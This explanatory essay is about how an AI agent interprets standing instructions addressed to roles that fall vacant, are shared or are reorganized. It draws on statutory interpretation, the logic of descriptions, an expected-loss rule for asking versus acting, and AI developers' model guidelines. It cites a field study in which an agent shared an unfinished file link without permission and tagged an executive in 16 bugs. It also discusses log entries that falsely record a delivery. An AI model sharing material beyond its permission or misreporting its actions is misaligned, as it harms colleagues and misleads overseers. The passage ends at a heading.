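# Vacant, shared, acting and reorganized roles in standing instructions to AI agents

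## What does "forward to the team lead" ask an AI agent to do?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks over many steps by reading messages, looking things up and acting through other programs. People who use agents at work often give them standing instructions, which apply to every matching case until someone withdraws them. Many of these instructions identify a recipient by role instead of by name. A role is a position in an organization, such as team lead or treasurer, that exists apart from the person in it. The person who occupies the role at a given time is its holder.

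An instruction like this works well while exactly one person holds the role and the agent can find out who that is. But sometimes a person leaves before anyone replaces them, two colleagues share the job, someone covers it for a month, or a restructuring renames the role or splits it in two. Even then, the agent has to do something with the next case that matches the instruction.

Suppose that in March the head of customer service at an online shop, the instruction giver, tells an AI agent to forward refund requests above $500 to the payments team lead. Tomas holds that role at the time, and the agent sends him about a dozen requests that month. In November the agent still has the same one-sentence instruction, and a customer asks for an $800 refund.

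### The role-tracking reading

If Tomas has moved to another department and Ines now leads the payments team, almost anyone would send the request to Ines. This is the role-tracking reading, on which "the payments team lead" means whoever holds the role when the agent acts. On the other reading, the phrase means Tomas, as though the head of customer service had typed his name. That reading is sometimes right. Someone who writes "Send these to the team lead, he knows this supplier" wants Tomas for what he knows, and Ines would be a poor substitute. Without such a hint, the role-tracking reading is much more likely, because someone who wanted Tomas in particular could have named him, and responsibility for refunds normally goes with the job.

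There is also an organizational reason for this. In *A Logic of Agent Organizations*, Dignum and Dignum (2018) set out a formal logic for organizations whose members may be software agents, and observe that an organization gains stability over time when it is structured around roles rather than individuals. An instruction that refers to a role inherits some of that stability, because nobody has to rewrite it each time somebody changes jobs.

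Legislatures settled on the same default long ago. A statute that imposes a duty on a registrar is also a standing instruction to an office-holder, and it may stay in force through many changes of registrar. Australia's general law on how to read other laws is the *Acts Interpretation Act 1901*, which the Office of Parliamentary Counsel last compiled with amendments up to December 2024. Under section 34AAA, if an Act gives a power or duty to the holder of an office "as such", that is, because of the office, the power or duty belongs to "the person for the time being holding or occupying the office or position". Under section 2(2), this rule, like the rest of the Act, does not apply if the law being interpreted shows a contrary intention. The refund agent would do well to use the same default and follow the role unless the instruction giver has shown that she meant a particular person.

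Section 17 of India's General Clauses Act 1897, which lawx.in reproduces in full, is a second version of the rule. It lets a drafter cover everyone "for the time being executing the functions of an office" by mentioning only the official title, and it applies to central Acts made after 3 January 1868. The Indian test is who carries out the functions of the position, whereas the test in Australia's section 34AAA is who holds or occupies it. Both tests identify Ines when she is at work. They may identify different people when she is on leave and a colleague does her work, and the Australian Act has separate provisions for people who only act in an office.

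The comparison with statutes has limits. The refund agent can usually message the head of customer service to ask what an instruction means, whereas an official reading an old Act cannot ask the parliament that passed it. No law obliges a company's agent to read its instructions as a court reads legislation. The statutes are useful because their drafters had to foresee, in general terms, that offices would change hands, fall empty and be renamed, which most people who write a one-line instruction to an agent have not done.

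### A role as a partial function

The Czech logician Pavel Tichý gave the role-tracking idea an exact form. He held that the phrase "the American president" denotes what he called an office, rather than a person. In *A Comparison of Tichý's and Prior's Approach to Definite Descriptions*, Číhalová and Rybaříková quote him describing an office as something that different individuals can occupy at different times. Duží and Číhalová, who work within his system in *Knowing who occupies an office*, model an office as a partial function, which is a rule that gives at most one output for any input and no output for some inputs.

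Tichý's functions take possible worlds as inputs as well as times, because somebody else might have become president. For one agent in one company, times are enough. Let T be the set of times and P the set of people. A role is then a partial function

r : T ⇀ P

where r(t) is the holder at time t, and r(t) is undefined when the role is vacant. On the role-tracking reading, the agent sends every refund request above $500 that it handles at time t to r(t). On the rival reading it sends them all to r(t₀), where t₀ is the day in March on which the head of customer service gave the instruction. Until Tomas leaves, r(t) and r(t₀) are the same man, which is why nobody notices in March that the sentence can be read in two ways.

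Arthur Prior, a founder of modern temporal logic, drew a related distinction between two senses of "the". In the weak sense, "the F" means the only thing that is F now, and in the strong sense, the only thing that is ever F. Číhalová and Rybaříková illustrate the strong sense with "the first president of the Czech Republic", which can never refer to anyone else. "The payments team lead" uses the weak sense. An instruction giver who wants the agent to keep forwarding to Tomas after he leaves the role can use the strong sense by writing "the person who led the payments team on 3 March".

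The function also explains why an agent that understands its instruction may still not know where to send anything. Raclavský points out in *Semantic Concept of Existential Presupposition* that a competent speaker understands "The Pope is popular" without knowing who the Pope is. Who holds an office is a fact about the world, so the agent has to look it up in a role record, meaning the directory, chart or schedule that lists who holds which role. The agent therefore acts on d(t), the name in the directory, rather than on r(t). If the personnel department updates the directory a week after Ines starts, d(t) is Tomas for that week while r(t) is Ines.

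Past deliveries are an even weaker guide than the directory. Tichý noted that the history of who has occupied an office does not fully define it. In his example, the president of the United States and the inhabitant of the White House are distinct offices that have had the same occupants. If Tomas both led the payments team and signed off the monthly accounts, every request forwarded from March to October went to someone who held both roles. Once two different people take over those roles, the agent cannot tell from the log alone which of them should get the $800 request.

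### When the description fits nobody, or fits two people

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, held that "the", in its strict use, involves uniqueness. He analysed "the father of Charles II was executed" as claiming that someone was the father of Charles II, that nobody else was, and that this person was executed. Likewise, "the payments team lead approved the refund" claims that at least one person leads the payments team, that at most one person does, and that this person approved the refund. On this analysis, the statement is false if two people lead the team. It is also false if nobody does, just as, for Russell, any statement of the form "the present King of France is so-and-so" is false. Russell knew that people speak more loosely and say "the son of So-and-so" when So-and-so has several sons, but he thought "a son" would be more correct.

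P. F. Strawson attacked this analysis in "On Referring" (1950). He held that someone who says that the King of France is wise takes for granted, rather than asserts, that France has a king. If there is no king then, as Raclavský summarizes the position, the question of truth or falsity does not arise. A university handout by Cohen (2008) describes the disagreement as one between entailment and presupposition. Russell held that the sentence entails that there is a king, so it is false if there is none, while Strawson held that it presupposes a king, so without one the speaker has not attributed anything to anybody.

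Both men were writing about statements, and an instruction is neither true nor false. But their disagreement also affects what counts as carrying out an instruction. On a Russellian reading, the refund instruction requires the agent to ensure that exactly one person leads the payments team and that this person gets the request. When the role is vacant, the agent fails unless it appoints a team lead, which a refund agent shouldn't do. On a Strawsonian reading, the instruction presupposes that there is a team lead, so if there is none, the agent can neither obey nor disobey it. The second reading seems closer to how people treat one another at work. They wouldn't blame a clerk for failing to deliver a letter to the holder of a vacant post, though they would blame him for throwing the letter away.

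For the agent's log, however, Russell's verdict looks right. Suppose that the role is vacant, and the agent sends the $800 request to the role's old mailbox and records that it forwarded the request to the payments team lead. On Russell's view, that entry is false, rather than lacking a truth-value. Strawson defended the central claim of his 1950 paper all his life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, but he came to accept that some sentences of this kind are plainly false. The summary on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, gives "The King of France is sitting in that chair" as an example where a truth-value gap is hard to believe in. Duží and Číhalová argue that a sentence about the king has no truth-value if there is no king, but that a sentence about something else is false if it mentions the king only in what it says about that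 thing. Raclavský reaches the same result for "Xenia speaks with the king of France", because he holds that verbs for episodes, such as speaking and eating, do not presuppose that the king exists. Forwarding is also an episode, and the log entry is about the request, so the entry is false. A manager who relies on it will believe that someone is dealing with the refund when nobody is.

Neither theory supplies a recipient, but Gottlob Frege's earlier treatment comes closer. As Russell reports it, Frege stipulated a denotation wherever the ordinary one was missing, so that "the King of France" denoted the empty class and "the only son" of a man with ten sons denoted the class of all ten. Russell thought this "plainly artificial", and it probably is as an account of what English phrases mean, but such stipulations are normal in office administration. A rule that post for an absent team lead goes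 to the department manager supplies a recipient where the phrase alone does not, and a mailing list that reaches both of two co-leads resembles Frege's class of sons. The refund example is a problem because nobody has made such a stipulation.

The ways in which a role can fail to yield one clear recipient can all be set out in terms of r.

| The payments team in November | What has happened to r |
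|---|---|
| Tomas has left and nobody has replaced him | r(t) has no value |
| Ines and Omar lead the team jointly | two people compete to be r(t), and a function allows only one |
| Omar is covering for a few weeks, or Ines and Omar each claim the post | r(t) has a candidate value, which is provisional or in dispute |
| The company has renamed the role, split it, merged it with another or abolished it | r itself has changed, or has come to an end |

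A vacant role differs from one whose holder is away. If Ines is on holiday, r(t) is still Ines, but she will not read the message for two weeks. Joint leadership fits the notation poorly, because Duží and Číhalová define an office as having at most one occupant. The easiest fix is to let the function return a set of people, {Ines, Omar}, but then the agent needs another rule on whether to write to one or both. Tichý's notion of a requisite helps when Omar is covering the role. A requisite is a property that anyone must have to hold an office, as the Czech president must be a Czech citizen. If the payments team lead must have authority to approve refunds and nobody has given Omar that authority, he may run the team every day and still not be a value of r.

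The function does not distinguish a vacant office from one that does not exist, and an agent needs that distinction. Číhalová and Rybaříková count the office of Czech president as unoccupied a century ago, when there was no Czech Republic, so their logic records a missing value in both cases. A vacant role will probably be filled again, and a request that is not urgent can wait until then. If the role no longer exists, waiting is pointless. An agent with orders to refer capacity problems to the Dutch gas monopolist, for example, would have waited indefinitely once the Netherlands opened its gas market to competition. Dignum and Dignum describe how the role of monopolist then disappeared, the hierarchy that depended on it collapsed, and the remaining companies had to find another way to coordinate.

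### What the forwarding is for

When r(t) has no clear value, the agent can look for someone to stand in. Who can stand in depends on why the head of customer service wanted the requests forwarded, which the verb "forward" does not specify. She may have wanted to inform the team lead, get a decision, hand over work, or get an independent check.

The instruction may be meant only to keep the team lead informed. For example, the team lead might watch large refunds to spot a faulty product, without acting on any single one. The agent then has a lot of freedom, because the customer's refund does not depend on the message. It can write to both co-leads or to whoever is covering, or keep the message for the next team lead. The worst likely outcome is that somebody reads an unnecessary e-mail.

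If the $800 request needs a decision, far fewer people can substitute, because the substitute must have the authority to approve or refuse it. An experienced payments clerk with a $200 limit cannot stand in, even if she knows the refund rules better than Tomas did. The finance director perhaps can, despite never having handled a refund. Sending copies to several people becomes risky, because one may approve the request and another refuse it.

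The opposite applies when forwarding means handing over work. In this case, the team lead was supposed to process the refund himself by checking the card details, making the payment and writing to the customer. The clerk is an excellent substitute if she has access to the payment system and time that afternoon, but the finance director is a bad one. If the request goes to two people, both could pay the refund, and the customer would get $1,600.

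An independent check is the purpose that most restricts who can stand in. A company may want a second person to look at large refunds so that nobody can pay out money alone, by fraud or by mistake. The stand-in must then be someone who had no part in the request. If Omar is covering as team lead but also promised the customer the refund, he could be told about the request, and could even process it, but he cannot be the check on it. The agent cannot be the check either if it recommended the refund.

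The wording may hint at the instruction's purpose. A dollar threshold suggests that the team lead is meant to decide or check something, since companies tend to limit the amount an employee may approve alone and would more often divide ordinary work by product or region. This is far from conclusive, because the head of customer service may just have wanted to hear about large requests, and forwarding a request can serve more than one purpose. Courts face the same difficulty with statutes, and section 15AA of the Australian Act directs them to the interpretation that best achieves the law's purpose.

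### Fallback, escalation and clarification

Apart from waiting, an agent without a clear recipient has three proper responses. In a fallback, the agent sends the matter to a substitute recipient under a rule that someone has stated or that the agent can reasonably infer. If the shop's handbook assigns the lead's mail to the deputy whenever the lead's position is empty, the agent sends the $800 request to the deputy and carries on. In escalation, the agent passes the matter to someone with authority to decide who should handle it. The agent might tell the manager above the payments team that the request has come in and the team has no lead, and ask who should take it. In clarification, the agent asks whoever gave the instruction what it should mean in the new situation.

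Escalation and clarification can go to the same person, for instance if the head of customer service also runs the payments department. An agent that escalates might ask, "Who should decide this $800 refund?", and the answer settles only that refund. To clarify the instruction, it could ask, "Where do you want refunds above $500 to go until the payments team has a lead?" The answer would cover every such request until the post is filled, but it can take longer to get while the customer waits. Whether the agent should escalate or ask for clarification depends on the stakes, the deadline and how clear the rule is.

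In practice, the most important part of the definition is the rule behind a fallback. An agent that sends the request to Omar because his name appears often in the payments channel is guessing rather than following a rule. If the purpose was an independent check, the agent may be sending the request to the person the check was meant to catch.

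## When should the agent use a fallback, escalate or ask?

Suppose Tomas left last week and the company has not replaced him. The shop's handbook has no rule for this. But whenever Tomas went on holiday, his automatic reply told people to contact Omar, a colleague who has authority to approve refunds. The agent can reasonably infer that Omar handles the lead's requests when there is no lead at work, but this could be wrong, for example if the department manager took over approvals when Tomas left. The agent has to decide whether to send Omar the $800 request or ask somebody first.

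### Weighing a mistake against a question

The choice depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the likely recipient, in this case Omar, is the right one, L the cost of a wrong delivery, and c the cost of a question. If the agent sends the request to Omar, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it pays c for certain and then delivers the request correctly. It should therefore send the request without asking when

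(1 − p)L < c

which is the same as

p > 1 − c/L

Minutes of working time are a convenient unit for L and c. Suppose p is 0.8 and a question takes 15 minutes, including reading it, checking the facts, replying and getting back to other work. Sending a routine refund request to the wrong person might waste 50 minutes, because that person has to work out what it is and pass it on, while the customer writes in again. The expected loss from sending it to Omar is then 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes, less than the 15 minutes a question takes, so the agent should send it. Equivalently, the threshold for p is 1 − 15/50 = 0.7, and 0.8 is above it.

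The result is different for a confidential complaint. Suppose the head of customer service has also told the agent to forward complaints about payments staff to the payments team lead, and a customer writes that someone on the team has misused her card details. If the complaint reaches the wrong person, the employee she accuses may hear of it before anyone has looked into it. If we count that harm as 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks, the expected loss from sending the complaint to Omar is 1,000 minutes and the threshold rises to 0.997. The agent would have to expect no more than one mistake in about 330 such deliveries. A few old holiday messages can't justify that much confidence, so the agent should ask.

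These figures are illustrative, but the agent does not need exact ones. With p at 0.8 and c at 15 minutes, the break-even point is a loss of 75 minutes, so the agent only has to judge whether a mistake would waste clearly more or clearly less time than that. If a mistake would waste less time than asking would take, the threshold is below zero and the agent should send the message however unsure it is. This is often true of messages that only keep the team lead informed.

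The agent should estimate p as the probability that the head of customer service would choose Omar if she knew that Tomas had left. This is different from the probability that Omar would be willing to process the request, since many helpful people would. A handbook rule that named Omar would put p close to 1, and the holiday messages might justify 0.8. The frequency of his name in the payments channel justifies much less.

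### Forty more refunds

The example has so far covered only the $800 request, but the head of customer service gave a standing instruction, which also applies to later refunds. Suppose 40 more routine refunds come in before the company fills the post, and the agent sends them all the same way unless someone corrects it. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 40 × 50 = 400 minutes, and a single 15-minute question could prevent it.

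| Matter | Loss if the recipient is wrong (minutes) | Expected loss at p = 0.8 (minutes) | Send without asking only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One routine refund | 50 | 10 | 0.7 |
| One confidential complaint | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 40 routine refunds sent the same way | 2,000 | 400 | 0.9925 |

An agent that applied the single-case rule to each refund as it arrived would never ask, because the expected loss of 10 minutes would always be less than the 15 minutes asking takes. It should consider the 40 deliveries together, because Omar is either the right recipient for all of them or for none. There is a four-in-five chance of losing nothing and a one-in-five chance of losing 2,000 minutes, or more than 33 hours. For n deliveries to the same recipient, the agent should ask when n(1 − p)L is greater than c. With these figures, it should ask when there are two or more refunds.

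The agent can send the urgent $800 refund request to Omar right away, tell the head of customer service that it has done so, and ask her where the others should go. This mixed policy has an expected loss of 25 minutes, 10 for the possible mistake and 15 for the question. Sending everything without asking has an expected loss of 410 minutes. Holding the $800 request until she answers loses 15 minutes plus the harm from the delay, so the mixed policy is better if that harm is equivalent to more than 10 minutes. Other refunds that arrive before she answers can wait, unless they are urgent too.

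One short message to the head of customer service is enough: "The payments team has no lead, so I sent today's $800 refund to Omar, who covered for Tomas on holidays. Should refunds above $500 keep going to him until there is a new lead?" She can answer yes or no. If Omar was the wrong choice, she may also be able to withdraw the request before he acts on it.

The mixed policy doesn't suit the complaint, because even one delivery to Omar has an expected loss of 1,000 minutes. But the agent can often reduce L by sending less information. It could tell the department manager that a complaint about payments staff has come in and ask who should read it, leaving out the customer's name and the accusation. She would then learn very little if she were the wrong person to ask.

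### When the assumptions fail

The 400-minute figure assumes that nobody corrects the agent, but Omar may reply to the first refund that it isn't his job. If the agent can count on that, the expected loss falls back to 10 minutes and it can send him the refunds without asking first. If Omar would put up with three refunds before saying anything, the expected loss is 30 minutes and asking first is worthwhile again. People are more likely to object to work they can't do than to work they can. Omar has the authority to approve refunds, so he may approve all 40 without realizing that the department manager wanted to see them.

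The calculation also assumes that the head of customer service knows the answer. Let q be the probability that she does. If she doesn't, the agent has spent 15 minutes and still has only Omar to go on, so for a single item, asking is worthwhile only when q(1 − p)L is greater than c. Even if q is 0.5, asking about the 40 refunds prevents an expected loss of 200 minutes, and asking about the complaint prevents 500. A confident wrong answer is worse than "I don't know", because it makes the agent stop looking.

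The agent's estimate of p may also be inaccurate. Suppose it puts the probability that Omar is the right recipient at 0.8 when it is really 0.65. The expected loss from not asking about the single refund is then 17.5 minutes, so the agent should have asked, which takes 15. The error wastes only 2.5 minutes on average, which is typical of cases near the threshold. Overconfidence does more damage when the stakes are high. If the agent puts p at 0.999 for the complaint when it is really 0.95, it skips a 15-minute question and accepts an expected loss of 250 minutes.

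### Deadlines, disclosure and authority

A deadline can increase the loss from asking. Suppose the shop has promised the customer an answer about her refund by five o'clock, breaking the promise would mean a loss of 60 minutes, and the head of customer service is on a flight until six. Waiting for the head's answer would now lose 75 minutes instead of 15. A wrong delivery would lose only 50, so the agent should send the request to Omar even if it is far from sure about him. The same deadline would not justify sending him the complaint, because the expected loss there is 1,000 minutes. The agent should instead look for someone else who can answer before five.

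The harm from disclosure is harder to estimate. The agent can redirect a refund request it sent to the wrong person, but it can't make Omar forget a complaint he has read. Putting the harm at 5,000 minutes suggests that two weeks of work would repair it, which may not be true for the customer. When a message would reveal something the recipient may have no right to know, the agent should probably hold the message rather than calculate the expected harm, and wait for a clear rule or an answer. Asking can also disclose information, as when an agent posts "Who should handle the complaint about Omar?" in the team's channel, where Omar can read it.

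The calculation also doesn't determine whom the agent should ask. The head of customer service may not have the right to choose the recipient. Suppose she replies that all refunds should go to Priya, a clerk who can approve payments up to $200. The agent now knows what the instruction giver wants, so p is 1, but Priya still can't approve an $800 refund. The head of customer service can't raise Priya's limit either, because the finance director sets it.

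Clarification and escalation differ mainly in whom the agent asks. If the agent is unsure what the instruction giver meant, and the choice is hers to make, it should ask her. If she has no authority over the matter, or the agent is unsure who does, it should go to someone who has that authority. For example, the head of customer service can decide who hears about large refunds, but the department manager or the finance director decides who may approve them.

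### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The new version is based on faithfulness to human intent. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, rather than simply follow instructions literally. The refund agent has to work this way while the role is vacant, because its instructions, read literally, give it no recipient.

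In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compares the new text with the old and reports that the model should cover all its bases where possible if a question is ambiguous. It should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. Answering both readings of a question works well in conversation, where the user can pick between them, but the same approach works badly when an agent has to deliver something. The agent would send the $800 request to both Omar and the department manager, who might both pay it, and it would disclose the complaint to two people instead of one.

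One of OpenAI's examples is close to the mixed policy. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may rely on a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. The refund agent does much the same when it tells the head of customer service that it chose Omar. But the person comparing jobs reads the answer before accepting an offer, while Omar may pay the refund before the head of customer service reads the agent's message.

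*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) says that a model should minimize irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the objective, reduce bad surprises and favor reversible approaches, and should balance all this against finishing the task quickly and effectively. The inequality covers part of this list, since irreversibility increases L and delay increases c. But OpenAI presents the list as an aid to judgment in gray areas, and denies that a single mechanical rule could settle them. Bad surprises are a good reason to agree, because the formula can miss the harm they cause. If Omar was the right person all along, the formula counts no loss, but the head of customer service may still stop trusting the agent if she finds out in December that he has been approving refunds for a month.

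The October revision changed this guidance. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces OpenAI's announcements, lists side effects among the revised topics, and Infobae reports clearer guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects is now at the user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Before the revision, as thezvi points out, it was at the root level, where no user could override it. The head of customer service could now perhaps tell the agent to send refunds to its best guess and not report each one, but she still couldn't give Priya a higher spending limit that way.

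Earlier OpenAI documents are more specific about messages and authority, though the October revision may have changed their wording. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that can be difficult or impossible to reverse, and calls for extra care with both. It also instructs the model to consider which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Forwarding a complaint by email is hard to reverse and depends on an assumption about who should read it.

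The 2025 version gives no authority by default to instructions in tool outputs, such as web pages or search results. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a clarification that month, which allows a model to sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A page of the shop's handbook that assigns the lead's mail to a deputy would probably qualify, because the head of customer service would expect the agent to follow it. A chat message in which someone from another team offers to take all the refunds probably wouldn't qualify, though the agent can treat it as evidence about who is available. The agent should check with someone who has authority before acting on the offer.

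The same release notes compare an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The agent may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The refund agent relies on implicit agreement when it infers that Omar should stand in for Tomas. The comparison also implies a limit, since a consultant might reasonably send a report to the client's deputy when the client has left but wouldn't choose the client's successor.

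According to thezvi, OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution, emphasizes character and virtue. If so, a model that follows the constitution would have to rely more on its own sense of when a conscientious colleague would ask. That may help in situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but it also makes it harder for the head of customer service to predict whether the model will ask her about a particular refund.

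OpenAI's rules do not make the agent's behavior entirely predictable. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations all support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example in which proceeding without asking loses an expected 10 minutes and asking takes 15 would teach it more. According to CNA, OpenAI also says its current models do not fully reflect the new document, so how often they ask in practice has to be measured separately.

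### Too many questions and silent mistakes

Even if each question an agent asks is worth 15 minutes by this calculation, its colleagues may not welcome the questions. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had added to their chats, documents and bug trackers. The agent could act without a request, for example by filing bugs or scheduling meetings. In June and July 2026 the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, for 45 minutes on average, and sorted their answers into themes. They deliberately chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't. The users had worked with it for anything from a week to five months, and 11 of the 17 were software engineers.

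One participant said that people would take the time to explain things to a junior colleague who needed help, but that when an agent needs help, they react with "you're supposed to bring value, what is this?" This is one person's impression, and the study did not measure how people respond to agents' questions. If the impression is right, c is higher for an agent than for a new employee. Doubling c to 30 minutes would lower the threshold for a single routine refund from 0.7 to 0.4, so the agent should ask about such refunds less often. It would hardly affect the case for asking about all 40 together, where the expected loss is 400 minutes.

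Among the other participants, one found the agent's messages so distracting that the team chat lost its focus, and another began to ignore the agent after learning not to trust it. This suggests that c and q depend on the questions the agent has already asked. If it asks about every $510 refund, the head of customer service may have stopped reading its messages by the time it asks about the complaint. She may also not have agreed to receive them. Teams in the study could restrict the agent's private messages to people who had accepted them, so an agent may need another way to reach whoever has the answer.

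Qadri and colleagues, however, report several mistakes that a question could have prevented. The agent tagged one team's vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs, apparently because it assumed that an executive deals with bugs directly. As with the 40 refunds, a correct answer after the first bug could have prevented the other 15 mistakes. In another team, a participant told colleagues that a poster was coming along well, and the agent posted a link to the unfinished version, which its author did not want anyone to see yet. The agent had access to the file because it was in the team's folder, but nobody had given it permission to share the link.

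An agent can also make a problem look solved when it isn't. The same participant described a "bystander effect" in group chats, where colleagues stop answering a request for help once the agent reacts, because they assume someone is handling it. A silent fallback could have a similar result if Omar never opens the $800 request.

These findings are better evidence that such problems occur than of how common they are. The participants all worked for one company that was enthusiastic about new technology, and they described their experiences from memory. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, though they did not conduct the interviews and saw only the final insights and anonymized quotes. Much of the annoyance was also about unrequested advice and interruptions, and people may react differently to a question about an instruction they themselves gave.

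The evidence supports asking fewer small questions and telling people about the decisions the agent makes without them. It does not show that agents should ask less in general. For a single refund, a question isn't worth 15 minutes, but a one-line notice might be worth sending. If the head of customer service takes two minutes to read it and has an even chance of catching a mistake before it does any harm, the notice prevents an expected loss of five minutes. For the 40 refunds, the same notice would still leave an expected loss of 200 minutes, so the agent should ask. Notices can become a nuisance too, and a weekly list of refunds that went to a substitute is easier to read than a separate message about each.

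The agent also has to keep the answer. One participant in the study told the agent to stop responding so much, and it agreed, but the participant didn't know where it had stored the change. Spending 15 minutes on a question about 40 refunds is worthwhile only if the agent applies the answer to all 40. It should record who gave the answer and when it expires, because an instruction like "send them to Omar until there is a new lead" is temporary. If the person giving the instruction names a fallback in advance, the agent often won't need to interrupt her with a question.

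## What if nobody holds the role?

One Tuesday in November, the refund agent looks up the payments team lead and either finds no name or finds one but gets no reply. The role may be vacant because Tomas has left and the company hasn't replaced him. Tomas may still hold the role but be on holiday. Or Ines may have taken over on Monday, and nobody has updated the directory.

These states can look alike to the agent, but they call for different responses. If Ines has taken over, the agent doesn't need a substitute. If Tomas is back on Thursday, a request that can wait two days should wait for him. If the role is vacant, the agent doesn't know how long it would have to wait, since hiring someone could take a week or four months.

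### Vacant, away or out of date

A blank entry in the directory may not mean that the role is vacant. Somebody may have deleted Tomas's name without entering Ines's, or nobody may ever have filled in the field. Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* lists personnel tasks that companies can automate in Entra, its identity system. Several require the manager field to be filled in, so Microsoft evidently doesn't expect every company to have done so.

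An automatic reply is good evidence that Tomas is only away if it gives a return date, because he is unlikely to promise to return to a job he has left. A reply that reads "I no longer work in payments" shows that he isn't the lead, but not whether anyone has replaced him. A reply without a date could be one he forgot to switch off.

A closed account usually means that someone has left. By default, Microsoft's template for departing employees disables the account on the last working day and removes the person from all groups and teams. But another template disables accounts after 90 days without a sign-in by default, so a team lead on four months' parental leave could lose her account while still holding the role. An open account is also weak evidence that someone still holds a role, because Tomas would keep his if he moved to another department.

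The best evidence that a directory is outdated is a recent announcement, such as a message from the department manager saying that Ines starts as team lead on Monday. The agent should check who wrote the announcement and when the change takes effect. A September message about a November start isn't conclusive, since Ines may have turned the job down in October.

Records can be out of date even when a company maintains them. Entra lets a company make a group responsible for an AI agent and define the group by a rule, such as everyone with a certain job title. After a change, Entra can take up to 24 hours to recognize the right people as responsible, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*. Rencore, which sells software for governing such systems, counts how many of the people registered as responsible for an agent have disabled accounts.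 This suggests that records sometimes name people who have left.

Two pieces of evidence are often enough to tell an absence from a vacancy when one is not. An open account and a reply with a return date suggest that Tomas is away. A blank entry and a current job advertisement for a payments team lead suggest a vacancy. If the directory still names Tomas but his account is closed, his entry is probably out of date, but that doesn't show whether he has a successor. The agent can ask the personnel department, "Who leads the payments team today?" If the answer is Ines, the agent can carry out the original instruction.

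### Five routes for one refund

If the role really is vacant, the agent could hold the request, send it to the department manager, a deputy, or the payments team's shared queue, or return it to the head of customer service. How well each option works depends on why she wanted the request forwarded.

| Route | To inform the lead | To get a decision | To hand over work | To get an independent check |
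|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Good, since the next lead can read the backlog | Acceptable until the deadline | Poor, since the customer waits | Safe but slow |
| Up to the manager | Acceptable | Good if her authority covers $800 | Poor, unless she reassigns it | Good if she had no part in the request |
| Down to a deputy | Good | Good within his own limit | Good | Doubtful, since he may have worked on the request |
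| Across to the queue | Weak, since nobody in particular has to read it | Risky, since a clerk without authority may take it | Good if only one person can claim it | Poor, since someone involved may claim it |
| Back to the instruction giver | Of little use | Poor, unless she may approve refunds | Poor | Poor, since her own department raised the request |

Holding the request is safe only if somebody knows the agent is holding it. The agent should set a date to review the request and tell the department manager how many requests it is holding. Otherwise, the new lead may arrive in January to find that 40 customers have been waiting since November.

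The shared queue suits routine work because whoever is free can take the next item. If the software reserves each request for whoever claims it first, the queue also avoids the double payment that could result from e-mailing two people. But Priya may open the $800 request, see that it exceeds her $200 limit and put it back, and each of her colleagues may then do the same.

A deputy such as Omar is often the most useful recipient, but he may be a poor check, because in a small team the person who knows most about a refund has often already spoken to the customer or recommended the payment.

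Sending the refund back to the head of customer service rarely helps, since she can't pay it and probably can't approve it. But the agent should often ask her where to send such requests until there is a new lead, as the earlier calculation for 40 refunds showed.

If the agent can't tell what the forwarding was for, the department manager is probably the best choice. She can usually make the decision, is often independent of the request, and can pass on any work she has no time for. But a rule that always sends the agent one level up when a role is empty can fail badly if the manager is involved in the matter herself.

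### When the manager is the wrong person

Suppose a department manager, Marta, has promised an $800 refund to a customer who is an old friend, and she enters the request herself. When Tomas was team lead, the agent would have sent the request to him, so two people would have had to agree before any money went out, though Tomas was an imperfect check because Marta was his boss. Now that his role is vacant, the agent looks up the lead's manager and sends the request to Marta, who approves it. The log records an approval by a manager with enough authority, even though Marta both requested and approved the refund.

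This matters even if Marta is honest. She may have misread the order and offered $800 for goods that cost $80, and a second person would probably have noticed the mistake.

To prevent this, the agent should exclude anyone who made the request, handled it or stands to gain from it from checking it. The agent should send the request to the nearest manager above the vacant role who has the authority to approve it and isn't excluded. In this case the nearest manager is Marta, who is excluded, so the request goes to her own manager. If every manager with authority is excluded, as can happen in a small shop, the agent should hold the payment and report the problem rather than record a check that didn't take place.

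The rule depends on what the agent knows about X. If Marta's assistant typed in the request, the agent couldn't identify Marta by comparing account names. It would have to read the request and notice that Marta made the promise to the customer.

Complaints can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the customer whose card details were misused writes that she suspects "the manager who called me on Monday". There is no team lead to receive the complaint, so the agent sends it up to Marta, who is the manager that called. Marta now knows who complained and what the customer can prove.

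Leaving out the details protects less here than in the earlier example, because even a short notice that someone has complained about payments staff may warn Marta. The agent also can't exclude the subject of the complaint, because the customer hasn't named her. A recipient outside the payments department would be safer, such as the person in personnel who handles complaints about managers. If the agent doesn't know of one, it can privately ask the head of customer service where to send a complaint that may concern a payments manager.

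### Two legal rules for an empty office

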